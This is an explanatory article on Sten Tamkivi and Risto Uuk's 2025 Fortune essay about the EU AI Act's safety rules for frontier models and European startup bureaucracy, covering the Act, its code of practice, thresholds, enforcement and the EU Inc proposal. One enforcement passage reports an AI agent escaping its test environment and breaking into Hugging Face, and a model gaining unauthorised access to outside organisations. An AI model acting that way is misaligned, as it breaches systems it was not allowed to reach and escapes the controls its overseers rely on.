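# Sten Tamkivi on the EU AI Act and European AI competitiveness

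## Who Sten Tamkivi is and what the AI Act regulates

Sten Tamkivi is an Estonian technology entrepreneur and a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm that invests in young European companies. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to risk. On 20 May 2025, Tamkivi wrote about the Act in the American business magazine Fortune with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argued that national bureaucracy holds European startups back and that the Act's safety rules for the most capable AI models do not.

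Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the two men and more knowledge of the law. The AI Act has separate sets of rules for different kinds of company, and one set may apply to a startup even if another does not.

### From Skype to Plural

Tamkivi started his first company, Estonia's first digital media agency, in 1996, at 18. By his own account on Plural's profile page *Sten Tamkivi*, it led its market for a while and then crashed with the dotcom boom. He joined Skype, the internet calling company, about 18 months after it began, when it had some 50 employees. He stayed for eight years, until Microsoft bought it for $8.5 billion. He built up Skype's Estonian research and development office to 450 people and ran engineering for the desktop versions of Skype, which had more than 300 million monthly users.

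He then co-founded Teleport while he was an entrepreneur in residence at the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, a post that gives founders time to plan their next company. Teleport's first customers were remote workers who moved from country to country. It later turned to selling to businesses, and Topia, which runs relocation programmes for large employers, bought it in 2017. Tamkivi describes Teleport's mission as making "governments compete for every citizen". According to Seedcamp, a fund that invested in Teleport, his time at Skype first led him to think about this.

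His public work reflects the same idea of states as rival suppliers of services to mobile founders. He advised Toomas Hendrik Ilves when Ilves was president of Estonia, and he sat on the board of e-Residency, the state programme that gives foreigners a digital identity with which they can run an Estonian company online. This idea probably led him to look for Europe's problems first in its notaries and company registers, where he and Uuk found them in 2025. In November that year, he and his partner Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the money-transfer company Wise, moved Plural's parent company from Britain to Estonia. The move came amid talk of technology firms leaving Britain over expected tax rises, according to *Инвестиционный фонд Хинрикуса и Тамкиви привлек миллиард евро* (2026) in the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости.

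Plural dates from June 2022 and has six partners. Stanislavova (2026), in *Estonia’s Plural Raises €1B to Back European Deep Tech*, names Tamkivi and Hinrikus as co-founders.

### What he has said about AI rules

As of December 2026, the Fortune essay is the only substantial statement by Tamkivi on the AI Act found in web and news searches, which were less thorough in Estonian than in English. The searches found no post of his about AI rules on X or LinkedIn, and no interview on the subject with ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. The newspapers Postimees, Delfi and Äripäev have their own archives, which could contain other remarks.

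On other public occasions, he has usually spoken about companies and capital. On the Tech Talks Daily Podcast (2023), at a startup conference in Estonia, he discussed Europe's place in the technology industry and founders who back other founders. When Plural raised €1 billion in November 2026, *Plural raises €1bn for Europe’s defence, energy and AI founders* (Dina, 2026) reported his remarks on how much money a chip or fusion company needs before its first milestone. In Деловые ведомости's *Стен Тамкиви о привлеченном миллиарде* (2026), he described Tallinn as a city where a growing company can now raise tens of millions of euros without leaving. No dated statement has surfaced in which he calls the AI Act a burden on European startups, so that view should not be attributed to him, even though other venture investors have publicly endorsed it.

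Tamkivi and Uuk both signed the essay, which doesn't indicate who wrote which parts. Tamkivi may have drafted the passages on registering a company in Estonia, which relate to his e-Residency work, and Uuk the passages on testing AI models, which relate to Uuk's research, but this is only a guess. Tamkivi signed the whole text and is answerable for all of it. It is not known how much weight he would give each half if he wrote alone, or what he thinks of the parts of the Act that the essay doesn't discuss.

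### Uuk, his institute and the interests involved

Uuk, also an Estonian, had a closer connection with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's staff page *Risto Uuk*, he heads the institute's European policy and research work and "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, which he and Tamkivi defended in Fortune. Fortune's author note gives his job but leaves out his work on those provisions. He also sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board, is writing a doctorate at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and runs a newsletter on the Act with more than 50,000 subscribers.

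The institute makes grants, runs educational programmes and lobbies. Brakel and Uuk, introducing its EU team to an online forum, gave its purpose as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". It lobbies openly, with an entry in the EU's transparency register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU institutions. It prints its registration number in its publicity, including the description of Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. Still, an organisation with that purpose would want strong safety rules for powerful AI whatever their effect on European growth. Researchers from the institute and KU Leuven, both named in the essay, also helped run the expert survey it cites in favour of third-party assessment, meaning tests of a model by a body independent of its maker.

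Tamkivi stands to gain financially if AI startups have fewer rules to follow, because his venture firm, Plural, owns shares in them. SXSW London's speaker biography, *Sten Tamkivi*, credits him with leading investments in robotics, defence and AI firms, including Monumental, IXI and Labrys. In December 2026 Plural and the chipmaker Nvidia backed Hiverge, a British startup that uses AI to find better ways for software to perform calculations, according to Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers get Nvidia and Plural backing for UK AI startup Hiverge* (2026).

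These interests differ, but they do not conflict in the essay. Tamkivi and his co-author ask for less paperwork for startups, which suits the investor, and for continued testing of the largest developers' models, which suits the campaigner. Their agreement would be more telling if Tamkivi had defended rules that bind the companies he invests in. Still, he had no obvious commercial reason to defend any part of the Act, and he could have complained about bureaucracy without mentioning AI safety.

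### Two kinds of rule in one law

The AI Act covers anyone, inside or outside the EU, who puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the European market or uses an AI system there. According to the European Commission, it does not cover research and prototyping before release, or AI built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The defence exemption matters for an investor like Plural, whose best-known holdings include the defence company Helsing.

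The rest of the Act depends on the difference between an AI system and a general-purpose AI model. An AI system is a product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task and be built into many products.

The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition in the workplace (except for medical and safety reasons), and the bulk collection of face images from the internet to build databases. Most AI systems carry no new duties. Some products, such as chatbots, must make it clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

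The heavy obligations fall on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by existing EU safety law, or is itself such a product, as with medical software and some robots. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, hiring, credit, policing and migration. Both routes depend on what the system is for, so a five-person firm's software for filtering job applications is high-risk just as a multinational's would be.

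Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For some systems, an independent body must carry out the assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment if it later makes substantial changes to the system or its purpose. It must also have a quality management system, register the product in a public EU database and report serious incidents. Customers have duties too. For example, a bank that buys a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor the results and assign a person to oversee it. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

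General-purpose models have separate rules and a separate supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. A provider's basic duties are to document how its model works, give certain details to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties.

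An extra tier above this covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Commission's examples are help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, escape from human control, and large-scale manipulation of behaviour or beliefs. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them against intruders.

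The Commission presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A machine performing a billion billion (10^18) of them every second would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. Training on that scale is very expensive, so the threshold is a rough filter for large developers.

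The threshold is rough because it measures the effort that went into a model, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. The Commission may therefore accept a provider's case that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, or place a model below it in the tier. It can also adjust the threshold as technology changes.

One product can fall under both regimes. If a startup builds a hiring tool on a large American model, the American company answers to the AI Office for the model, including its systemic risks if the model is over the threshold. The startup does not have to test the model for its potential use in cyberattacks, but as the provider of a high-risk system, it is responsible for the hiring tool's conformity assessment. Uuk and Tamkivi wrote only about obligations like the American company's.

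The maximum fines also vary with company size. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A startup with €2 million in turnover risks at most €60,000, while a corporation with €100 billion risks up to €3 billion. For illegal uses, the maximum rises to €35 million or 7%. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

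### The situation in May 2025

When the essay came out, the bans had been in force since February, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect on 2 August, less than eleven weeks later. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has since postponed them. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the change more cosmetic than real. The main debate that spring was over the code of practice, a voluntary document on how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act.

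Independent experts were drafting the code with the AI Office's help, in a process involving nearly 1,000 interested parties. Although voluntary, the code was important because the Act sets out what providers must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards and codes. Companies that sign the code can prove their compliance by following it, while others have to satisfy the regulator another way. The Commission's summary of the law, for instance, lists evaluations of the most advanced models as a requirement but doesn't specify how much of that work outsiders should do. A company that wanted lighter obligations in practice therefore had good reason to try to influence the draft.

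Companies had already pressed the EU while legislators were negotiating the Act. At the time, Estonia's former president Kersti Kaljulaid warned in Time magazine against letting a handful of technology firms hold the political process "to ransom" (*Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People*). In 2025 Uuk and Tamkivi wrote that big technology companies and their industry associations were pressing the EU to cut its AI rules in the name of innovation. Both they and Csernatoni (2025) saw the mood in Brussels changing. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published on the same day as their essay, Csernatoni warned that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a maker of international norms.

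The pressure grew over the following weeks. By mid-June the Commission was reportedly considering a delay. *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More* (Jahangir, 2025) lists among the reasons industry lobbying, trouble finishing the technical standards and objections from the US government. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, wanted the rules postponed. So did the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, and the head of the German engineering company Bosch, according to The Next Web's *‘Europe is not the US’* (2025).

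On 30 June, dozens of European startups and investors published a letter asking for a pause in the AI Act's rollout. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) named the AI companies Synthesia and Lovable and the investor Harry Stebbings among the signatories. People in Tamkivi's own trade had now joined the campaign against the rules, which he had helped to present six weeks earlier as the work of big technology companies.

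## Tamkivi's case for keeping the safety rules for the largest AI models

Tamkivi and Uuk defended the AI Act's safety and security rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. They argued that the about ten companies worldwide that build such models can afford to comply, so relaxing the rules would do little for European startups.

That conclusion assumes that the burden stays with the large developers, which the two men did not discuss. Many AI startups build their products on someone else's model. If testing makes a developer release a model late in Europe, or charge more for it, its European customers share the burden. Uuk and Tamkivi also gave no figure for what compliance costs. They called it "ludicrous" to claim that the tests would be too burdensome for companies with such resources. They are probably right about the direct cost, since a few weeks of outside testing is a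 small expense for Google or Meta.

They added that the companies were going back on their word. In July 2023 seven American developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. At the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including France's Mistral AI, agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". These promises show that the developers thought outside testing was workable. But a company can consistently favour testing on its own terms and oppose a legal duty backed by fines, so the promises don't prove bad faith.

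Uuk and Tamkivi also wrote that dropping AI tests to help European innovation is like dropping checks for hazardous material in Chinese toys and hoping that Europe will then make and export more toys. But EU safety law covers toys wherever they are made, so scrapping the checks would cut costs for European toymakers too. The analogy works for AI only if the rules don't apply to most European companies.

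Finally, they argued that strong rules for powerful technology would raise trust in it, which matters in a culture they called risk-averse. The European Commission similarly predicts that more trust will increase demand from companies and public authorities, but neither offers evidence for its claim.

### What the code requires

The Commission published the final code of practice on 10 July 2025, seven weeks after the essay. Only one of its three chapters, the one on safety and security, covers models with systemic risk. The text is available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

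A developer that signs this chapter must write a framework stating which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. Before it releases a model, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the model again. It then reports these steps to the AI Office.

Third-party assessment supplements the developer's own tests. Developers must give outside evaluators enough access, time and computing power to do the work properly. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous abilities. Under the code, 20 business days is considered long enough for most evaluations.

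Uuk and Tamkivi wrote that outside evaluation applies "under certain conditions", and the final code has two exemptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must know the reference model well. A cheaper version of a company's own earlier model could qualify, but a model that sets new records could not. A developer is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

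These rules are much lighter than those for medicines, which Uuk and Tamkivi offered as a model alongside aviation and finance. A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. An AI developer needs no licence to release a model, chooses its own evaluators, and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This difference supports the claim that large companies can cope with the AI rules, but the rules also give the public less protection than the comparison suggests.

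### The expert survey

As evidence that third-party assessment works, Uuk and Tamkivi cited *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), an expert survey from four institutions, including Stanford and the Future of Life Institute. They did not mention that Uuk was its first author. Three of its six authors, including Uuk, worked at the institute.

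The researchers drew up a list of 27 safety measures and asked 303 experts to rate them; 76 (25%) replied. The experts said how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and harmful bias. For independent audits before release, agreement ranged from 62% to 87% across the four risks, which are the figures the essay cites. Almost two-thirds of respondents also put such audits among their ten preferred measures. Agreement was slightly higher for reporting safety incidents, at 70% to 91%.

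Uuk and colleagues selected people for their publications, positions and reputation, and found some through professional networks, so the sample was not random. Academics and staff of non-profit organisations made up 80% of those who answered. Only six people (7.9%) came from industry, which had made up 17.2% of those invited. The researchers acknowledged that this could tilt the results towards caution and leave out practical knowledge.

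The instructions matter even more for the essay's argument, because respondents had to suppose that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. The survey therefore measured what experts think of audits that go well. Some warned in their comments that the field lacks standard methods and that auditors might not be independent. The 98% who considered audits feasible were judging whether the science and technology were ready, not what audits would cost. The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists in AI risk value outside testing, but it provides no evidence about the burden on companies.

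### Signatures and enforcement

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta rejected the code as too restrictive. No Chinese company had signed when TechInformed reviewed the list, and none appears on the Commission's later list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

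In their essay, Uuk and Tamkivi wrote that "global behemoths like Meta and Google" would use the code and that it had little to do with European startups. Meta refused to sign it, while several smaller European companies signed, including Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs in Germany and Pleias in France. Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models, so the claim about startups is true only of the safety chapter.

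The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office prefers to hold informal technical discussions with companies before using its formal powers.

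The Office used those powers within weeks. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He adds that companies in the systemic-risk tier had to answer extra questions. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), so the rules for general-purpose models as a whole apply to well over ten firms.

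Two incidents that summer had made the debate over these rules more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and asked for more, including on external evaluation. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny, relays this from Euronews and adds that lawyers disagree on whether the Act applies. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research and testing before release.

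In September a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported. The Office has few people for such work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. The incidents strengthen the case for testing powerful models, since loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the dangers the rules are meant to address, but they are not evidence about whether the rules slow European companies down.

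### How many companies the rules reach

The figure of about ten companies was sound in May 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI, has listed 33 models it estimates were above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by mid-2025. They came from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, one Saudi and one European, Mistral. The group could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers.

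No comparable count exists for December 2026, but the number is certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that there were about 30 models in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Steady growth from 30 to 165 would give about 65 models now. This is only a rough guide, partly because not every model above the threshold is subject to the rules and one company can have many models. OpenAI and Google together account for 14 of the 33 on Epoch AI's list.

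Still, the threshold is getting easier to cross. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.6 times the threshold. At that rate, just reaching the threshold would cost roughly $10 million before salaries and failed experiments, an amount that a well-funded European startup can raise.

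The drafters of the safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon catch hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced, and urged the Commission to update it or find a better test. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Even a threshold ten times higher would only delay the problem. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that higher level by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

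Tamkivi's premise could therefore become false even if the law does not change. If the Commission keeps the current threshold and rarely grants exceptions, the tier will gradually include companies much smaller than Google, some of them European. However, the code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, and they can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

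### Mistral and companies that adapt other firms' models

Mistral is the clearest exception to the claim that the tier has little to do with European startups. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large took 1.1 times the threshold amount of compute and that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 times. Both estimates are imprecise, and Mistral Large may have fallen below the threshold. Mistral could also argue that such a model is not among the most advanced, and if the Commission agreed, the model would leave the tier.

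If Mistral is in the tier, it has the same testing duties as much larger American rivals, and the fixed costs of a testing team take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. But in September 2025 Mistral announced a €1.7 billion funding round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. It also signed the full code, which suggests that it found the duties bearable. So Uuk and Tamkivi were wrong to leave Mistral out, but its case does little to weaken their claim that companies in the tier can afford to comply.

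Far more European companies adapt existing models than train large ones from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025), such a company counts as the provider of a new model, as a rule of thumb, only if its additional training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how high that is. Epoch AI estimates that training its largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A startup that adapted it would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 more, which alone is above the systemic-risk threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own examples, takes a tiny fraction of that. Most startups that adapt models are therefore well outside the tier, as Tamkivi and Uuk assumed, although their products may still count as high-risk AI systems.

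### Checks in the United States and China

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, so within the EU it legally binds American and Chinese developers as well as European ones, despite the common worry that it restrains only Europe's own. The companies do get different treatment in their home countries.

American developers now face checks at home. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as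 licensing in practice, even though the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The American system is in some ways harsher than the European one, because the government has taken models off the market. It is also harder to plan for. Developers can read the EU's code in full, but the Trump administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The government does the checking itself under both the order and the interventions, so neither is the kind of independent testing Uuk and Tamkivi defended.

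China has had compulsory checks for longer. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These checks are largely about political control, as the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures don't cover services that are not offered to the public in China, so a Chinese company could release a model abroad without passing these checks.

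Chinese developers may also find it easier to avoid the European rules in practice. DeepSeek, one of the best known, does not appear on Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold, so the Commission would have to add its models to the tier individually. The rules are also harder to enforce against a company that has no European office and publishes its models for anyone to download. A foreign developer that dislikes the rules can stay out of the European market, which Mistral can hardly do.

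## The business bureaucracy Tamkivi wants to cut

Tamkivi and Uuk wanted the EU to leave the safety rules for the largest models alone and cut "plain old business bureaucracy" instead. They complained that founders in some member states need weeks or months to set up a company, and that companies face new national paperwork whenever they hire, raise money or look for customers in another EU country. The EU aims to be a single market, in which goods, services, capital and people move among member states as they do within one country, but Tamkivi and Uuk argued that it is not yet one for startups.

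Uuk and Tamkivi wanted countries where founding a company is slow to make it easier, and they wanted more harmonised EU standards so that every member state would accept documents from the others. They also listed shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk and a failure to make use of foreign talent, but suggested no specific reforms for these. Those problems are harder to solve than a slow company register, and may well matter more.

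### Ten minutes in Estonia, weeks in Belgium

Their main example is founding a company. By their account, a founder in Estonia fills in an online form in ten minutes and pays the state roughly €200. A founder in Belgium pays more than €1,000 in notary fees, has to visit a bank in person to open an account, and may wait weeks to finish the rest. In Greece or Italy, the process can take months.

The difference in fees is at least about €800. That is a nuisance for someone starting a firm with their own savings but trivial for the companies Tamkivi invests in. A software startup can often prove its idea with a seed round (early investment) of €1.5 million, he said in November 2026, in remarks that Dina reported. €800 is about 0.05% of that. If the Belgian notary charged twice as much, the difference would still be only 0.12% of the round.

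The wait can cost a startup more than the notary. If a three-person startup spends €20,000 a month, a month in which it cannot sign contracts or receive an investor's money could cost it up to 25 times the difference in fees. But most startups would lose less than that, because the founders can write software in the meantime, and the loss would be a one-time one.

A Belgian founder can already avoid the notary by setting up an Estonian company through e-Residency, a programme on whose board Tamkivi once sat. The programme's *Europa als Business Plattform* (2026) promotes Estonia's digital infrastructure as the model for a Europe-wide company form. However, a company run from Belgium may still have to pay taxes and submit filings there, and an Estonian registration does little to help it grow in France or Spain.

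### Hiring, selling and raising money across borders

Obstacles to growth probably cost a company far more than founding it does. *Fixing Fragmentation*, an article by the venture capital firm Speedinvest, cites a European Central Bank estimate that barriers to trade within the EU are equivalent to a 65% tariff on goods and a 100% tariff on services. A 100% tariff would double the price of an Estonian software service for a customer in Portugal. Economists usually infer such figures from how much less countries trade than a model predicts, so the totals include the effects of language and habit as well as law. Still, even a small fraction of that tariff would soon cost a growing company more than €800.

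Unfamiliar company law does the clearest damage when startups raise money. Andreas Klinger, an investor who helped start a campaign for a single European company form, described two cases in Tech.eu's *Entrepreneurs and investors launch EU Inc* (2024). In one, a well-known education technology investor pulled out of a startup's first round a few weeks before closing, after noticing that the startup was a GmbH, Germany's standard limited company. In the other, an investor considered putting $20,000 into a Slovenian company, learned that it would take a local lawyer and an afternoon of explanations, and decided it wasn't worth the time.

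These anecdotes come from a campaigner, but the arithmetic behind them is sound. A $2,000 legal bill would be 10% of a $20,000 investment but only 0.1% of a $2 million one, so unfamiliar law puts off small early investors most. According to the campaign's website, EU Inc, less than 18% of first-round investments in Europe are pan-European. The share is probably low partly because investors prefer founders they can easily meet.

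The United States offers better evidence. Silicon Continent's *Calling something the 28th regime does not make it one* reports that late-stage firms became four times more likely to attract investors from other states when federal rules let companies bypass state securities laws. That change concerned the sale of shares, not the founding of companies, but it suggests that common rules can bring in money that legal differences had kept out.

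Uuk and Tamkivi proposed only one cross-border remedy, mutual recognition of documents, and it would help with only part of this. A Portuguese bank might accept an Estonian company's registration papers as they are, which would save time. But the company would still have to follow Portuguese employment law when hiring in Lisbon, and a foreign investor would still have to understand Estonian company law.

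### Bradford and Draghi on why Europe lags

Uuk and Tamkivi relied on Anu Bradford and Mario Draghi for the wider causes. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, is known for the idea of the "Brussels effect", the EU's power to set rules that companies follow worldwide. She was their source for the problems they offered no remedy for, and for the lack of a true digital single market. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness in 2024. In their summary, he names fragmentation, insufficient investment and regulatory complexity as key barriers, and calls for investment and harmonised rules.

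Draghi's figures describe a large gap that opened before the AI Act existed. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) quotes his finding that Europe "largely missed out on the digital revolution led by the internet" and has only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies. In 2023, the year before the Act became law, AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. The Act cannot have caused the gap, although it could make catching up harder. Older EU laws on data and online services could have contributed, alongside other causes.

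People who want more uniform rules across countries and people who want lighter rules can both cite Draghi, who, Csernatoni writes, blamed Europe's weak competitiveness largely on "inconsistent, restrictive regulation". Csernatoni herself thinks that fragmented markets, scarce risk capital and dependence on American cloud companies hold European AI back far more than regulation does. But in ICDS's *Kristen Michal* (2026), the interviewer put Draghi's case to Estonia's prime minister as a message that Europe had become bogged down in its own constraints and regulations.

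Tamkivi and Uuk clearly preferred the first reading. They cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said the code of practice for general-purpose models would prevent a patchwork of different national rules. On this view, one EU law on AI is a form of harmonisation. The argument works well for the largest models, which have a single EU supervisor, but less well for high-risk AI systems, which national authorities could treat differently from country to country.

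### EU Inc

The most ambitious attempt to cut the bureaucracy Tamkivi complained about is EU Inc, a proposed optional company form valid across the EU. It is also called the 28th regime because it would exist alongside the 27 national ones. A group of founders and investors launched a campaign for it in October 2024, and more than 26,000 people have signed up. IO+'s *European startups reject watered-down EU-Inc proposal* (2026) reports that half of the founders surveyed by the investment firm Atomico ranked an EU-wide company structure among their top three policy priorities.

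The Commission published its proposal on 18 March 2026. It would let founders register a company online within 48 hours for less than €100. The Estonian registration described in the Fortune essay costs more but takes ten minutes. According to Tech.eu's *100 days to save EU Inc* (2026), the proposal also includes more flexible company rules and a European scheme for stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Startups use options to attract people they cannot afford to pay in full, but many European countries tax employees on them before they have made any money.

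The proposal then went to the European Parliament, whose Legal Affairs Committee was due to take up amendments in September, and to the Council, which represents the national governments. Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026) announced on 23 October that the governments had agreed their negotiating position. They had taken out much of what the campaign wanted. Bologa (2026), in *Europe’s EU Inc. Runs Into Trouble*, lists the changes:

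- Companies would deal with 27 national registers and not a single European one.
- National authorities could challenge a company's choice of where to register.
- The simplified rules for winding up a failed company are gone.
- The guaranteed delay in taxing options would apply only to companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in annual revenue.

On 19 November the campaign asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw the proposal and start again. The three institutions still had to negotiate a final text, and the campaigners doubted that the talks would restore what the governments had removed. The Commission had wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, which Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) had already described as difficult in October. EU Inc's *Roadmap*, the campaign's own timetable, schedules the founding of the first such company for 2027.

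Notaries and trade unions led the opposition. Notaries stood to lose business, but they also argued that fraud would spread without their checks. Unions feared that companies would register wherever labour law was weakest. In Germany, for instance, employees of large companies can elect members of the supervisory board. Without new rules, a startup might register in Belgium, hire mostly in Germany and avoid giving its workers those seats. The German cabinet backed a bill to close this loophole the day before the campaigners made their appeal.

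Uuk and Tamkivi's title contrasts red tape with safeguards, but the two are hard to tell apart. In their example, a Belgian notary charges a fee they regard as waste, though notaries describe their work as protection against fraud. The essay defends AI testing on the grounds that independent verification builds public trust, and a notary could make the same argument. Uuk and Tamkivi may still be right that AI tests are worth their cost and notary fees are not, but to show this, they would have to compare how much harm each prevents.

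Even the version of EU Inc that the campaigners want would leave much of the cost of expansion in place, because they accept that employment protections should apply where people work and that taxes should follow economic activity. Silicon Continent would also harmonise some labour provisions, tax filing and compliance. Without those changes, EU Inc would help a startup much more with raising money than with hiring.

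### The contracts investors use

It might not do enough to help startups raise money either. Enriques, Nigro and Tröger (2026), in *EU Inc*, a commentary published by Bocconi University, argue that quick registration will not attract fast-growing startups unless the law also protects the contracts that investors and founders sign. They wrote in May, before the governments weakened the proposal, so their objection also applies to the earlier text that the campaigners want restored.

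Venture investors invest in companies that may fail and that the founders know far better than they do, so they often ask for more rights than ordinary shareholders have. Suppose an investor pays €5 million for 25% of a company, on the condition that the investor gets the €5 million back first if the company is sold cheaply. If it sells for €8 million, the investor receives €5 million and the other shareholders split the remaining €3 million. Without the condition, the investor would receive €2 million. Investors may also gain more control if the company does badly.

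Such terms are usually split between the company's articles of association (its basic rules) and a separate shareholders' agreement. Some countries, including Italy and Germany, forbid some of these terms or leave their validity uncertain. Legal professionals may refuse to put them into company documents, and a court may later strike them down. An investor who cannot rely on a contract will ask for a larger share of the company or stay away.

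The Commission offers standard templates for the articles. Enriques and his co-authors object that it offers none for the shareholders' agreement, so national law would still govern half of the deal. They also think the Commission overemphasises balance between shareholders, when venture deals are unequal by design, and that the standard articles are not clearly protected from later court challenges. They want investors, founders and specialised lawyers to help draft both documents, and stronger legal protection for companies that use them.

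This is a more serious problem for Tamkivi's own trade than a slow company register. The Fortune essay says nothing about it except that raising capital gets harder across borders.

### Where Tamkivi stands on EU Inc

No statement by Tamkivi for or against EU Inc has surfaced. The Fortune essay came out seven months after the campaign began and doesn't mention it. But Silicon Canals' *EU entrepreneurs propose pan-European startup entity ‘EU Inc’* lists his firm, Plural, among the official backers of the original petition. The launch announcement by EU Inc (2024) includes his partner Taavet Hinrikus, but not Tamkivi, among the first signatories. Neither Tamkivi nor any other Plural partner is among the signatories that Tech.eu printed under the campaign's letter of September 2026.

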